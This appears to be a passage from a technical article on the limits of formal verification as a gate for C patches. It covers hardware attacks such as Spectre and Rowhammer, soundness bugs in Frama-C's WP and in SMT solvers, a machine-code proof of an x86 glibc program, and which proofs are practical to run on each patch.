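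Hardware can also break a guarantee that holds for the program's instructions. In the Rowhammer attack, published in 2014, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A flipped bit can change a length after the program has checked it.

Spectre, published in 2018, targets length checks. A processor often predicts the result of a comparison and continues before the comparison finishes. In the patched `read_payload`, it can predict that the message fits and start reading past the packet. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the reads leave traces in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can recover a byte from those traces if the program used it to choose another address, for example as an index into a table. `read_payload` only copies bytes and doesn't use them to choose addresses. A bounds proof doesn't identify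 functions that do, because the verifier's model leaves out the cache and the processor's predictions.

### Bugs in Frama-C and the solvers

Frama-C's developers aim for a sound verifier, one that never proves a false statement, but their own records show that the tools have sometimes fallen short. ghulette (2016), in *Switch statements seem to be unsound*, reported a missed error in a function of this form:

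```c
int pos;
/*@ requires pos != 9;
    assigns pos;
    ensures pos != 9; */
void set_pos(int mode) {
  switch (mode) {
    case 0: break;
    case 1: pos = 9; break;
  }
}
```

The call `set_pos(1)` sets `pos` to 9, so the postcondition is false, but WP didn't detect the error until the user removed the line for case 0, which does nothing. If such a variable had been an array index and the postcondition its limit, WP could have used the false limit to prove that an out-of-bounds access in a caller was safe. The developers rated the bug as major and fixed it.

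In 2021 Frama-C's developers replaced WP's engine, the part that computes the formulas, to fix many problems with control flow and the lifetime of local variables. The release notes for Frama-C 23 call the old engine unsound. The new one dropped support for loops built with `goto` and for contracts on single statements, both because of soundness bugs, and the current manual still lists them as unsupported. Dropping a feature is a reasonable choice for a verifier used as a gate, because the gate then rejects patches that need the feature instead of merging them on the basis of a wrong proof.

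Some verifier errors are missing checks. Frama-C's *Changelog* records that version 30 added an overflow assertion for the remainder operator `%`, which both RTE and Eva had lacked. For 32-bit integers, this overflow occurs only when -2,147,483,648 is divided by -1, which crashes the program on common PC processors. An attacker who controlled both values could have crashed a program even though Frama-C had proved all its run-time checks. The same release fixed a possible unsoundness in how Eva handled writing zeros to neighbouring memory.

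Some gaps come from limits in the memory model. A C struct can contain bitfields, members that occupy only a few bits. When Ferreol and colleagues tested version 27.1, WP ignored the width of a one-bit field and treated it as a whole byte. Suppose a program stores 16 in a four-bit field `count` and then accesses `a[count - 1]` in an array of 16 elements. The field can hold only 0 to 15, so it ends up containing 0 and the program accesses `a[-1]`. WP would compute the index as 15, which is within bounds. For unions, which store different types in the same memory, WP did print a warning that its results might be unsound.

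The solvers can also be wrong. In *Prove of \false*, jens (2019) reported that the prover E had proved the statement `false` through WP, and suspected a bug in E. A gate that relies on such a prover could accept any patch.

The most systematic evidence comes from Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su, who tested Z3 and CVC4 in 2020. Their tool combines two formulas with known answers into a third whose answer is also known, then checks the solver's answer against it. They found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which affected soundness. The dangerous error for a gate is a wrongly reported contradiction, because the gate treats it as a proof. Missing a real contradiction only makes the gate reject a good patch. WP and GNATprove both use Z3 and CVC4's successor, so both carry this risk.

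A project can limit the danger by keeping small faulty functions that the verifier must reject, such as the one with the `switch` statement and the off-by-one version of `read_payload`. After each update of the verifier or a solver, it should run the verifier on these functions and then verify the whole program again. Updates can also add obligations. Since version 32, Frama-C checks whether pointers are aligned, meaning that the address suits the type of data, so unchanged code that passed under version 31 can fail.

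For ordinary bounds checks, these bugs are probably a smaller risk than a bad contract. The proof obligations for `read_payload` involve only addition and comparison, which every solver handles with its most heavily used code.

### Proving the compiled program

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove statements about the machine code. The October 2026 proofs for 123 libraries did this for RISC-V processors. On 30 October, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86. Leip describes it as probably the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

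The proof starts when Linux loads the program and ends when the program exits. It covers glibc's start-up code, memory allocation, input and output. Like the RISC-V proofs, it removes the compiler from the trusted base. It also removes the C library, because it analyzes the library's actual instructions as part of the program. A false contract for a library function therefore can't invalidate the proof.

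This makes the proof much harder. Before a plain C program's own code starts, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler C library in the RISC-V proofs. musl's function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions on RISC-V. The glibc version that Zellic had to analyse has 316, with 45 jumps and 12 exits, because programmers optimised it by hand for recent processors.

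In exchange, the proof needs new assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine. When a program starts, glibc chooses among several versions of its functions according to the processor, so on another model the program may run code that the proof never covered.
- Linux provides either no vDSO or exactly the one from the test system. The vDSO is a small piece of code that Linux places in every process, so an update of the operating system can change it.
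- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
- Nothing outside the process interferes with it, and nobody has changed glibc's behaviour through its special settings.

The model covers single-threaded programs that load at a fixed address and contain all their libraries in one file. Most Linux programs load their libraries separately, so a glibc update replaces part of the program without any patch to the program's own code. The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc starts up, although it limits what the program may output before then. Every run that reaches the program's own code must end in a specified way.

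The proof therefore does not cover several of the errors from the start of this section. It misses heap exhaustion because of its assumption about memory requests, and data races because it considers only a single thread. It also misses Spectre, unless the processor model includes speculative execution. It does rule out ordinary compiler bugs and errors in the C library, and people have to check the x86 model only once for all programs.

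### Which proof to run on every patch

A gate has to accept or reject each patch, preferably within minutes. WP can do that because it re-verifies only the changed functions. A machine-code proof, by contrast, may need repairs throughout after a one-line patch, even where the source code is unchanged.

Many open-source projects release source code and leave the compiling to others. Debian, Fedora and a phone manufacturer may build the same library with different compilers and options, and each build would need its own machine-code proof. A source-level proof applies to all builds that match its machine description, as long as their compilers work correctly.

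It therefore makes sense to run the source-level proof on every patch and to reserve machine-code proofs for releases of programs that justify the extra effort, such as a messaging app's encryption library or the control software of a medical device. Whoever builds the release can produce the machine-code proofs, since they know the exact compiler and libraries. Translation validation is an intermediate option for projects that already have source-level proofs.

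Small projects with neither option can still test the layers they have to trust by compiling each patch with two different compilers, running the results on the same inputs with a sanitizer, and comparing the output. For `read_payload`, the inputs would include packets of every length from 1 to 256 bytes, with all 256 possible first bytes at each length, or 65,536 packets in total. Running them takes seconds and would very likely expose a length check that a compiler had mistranslated.
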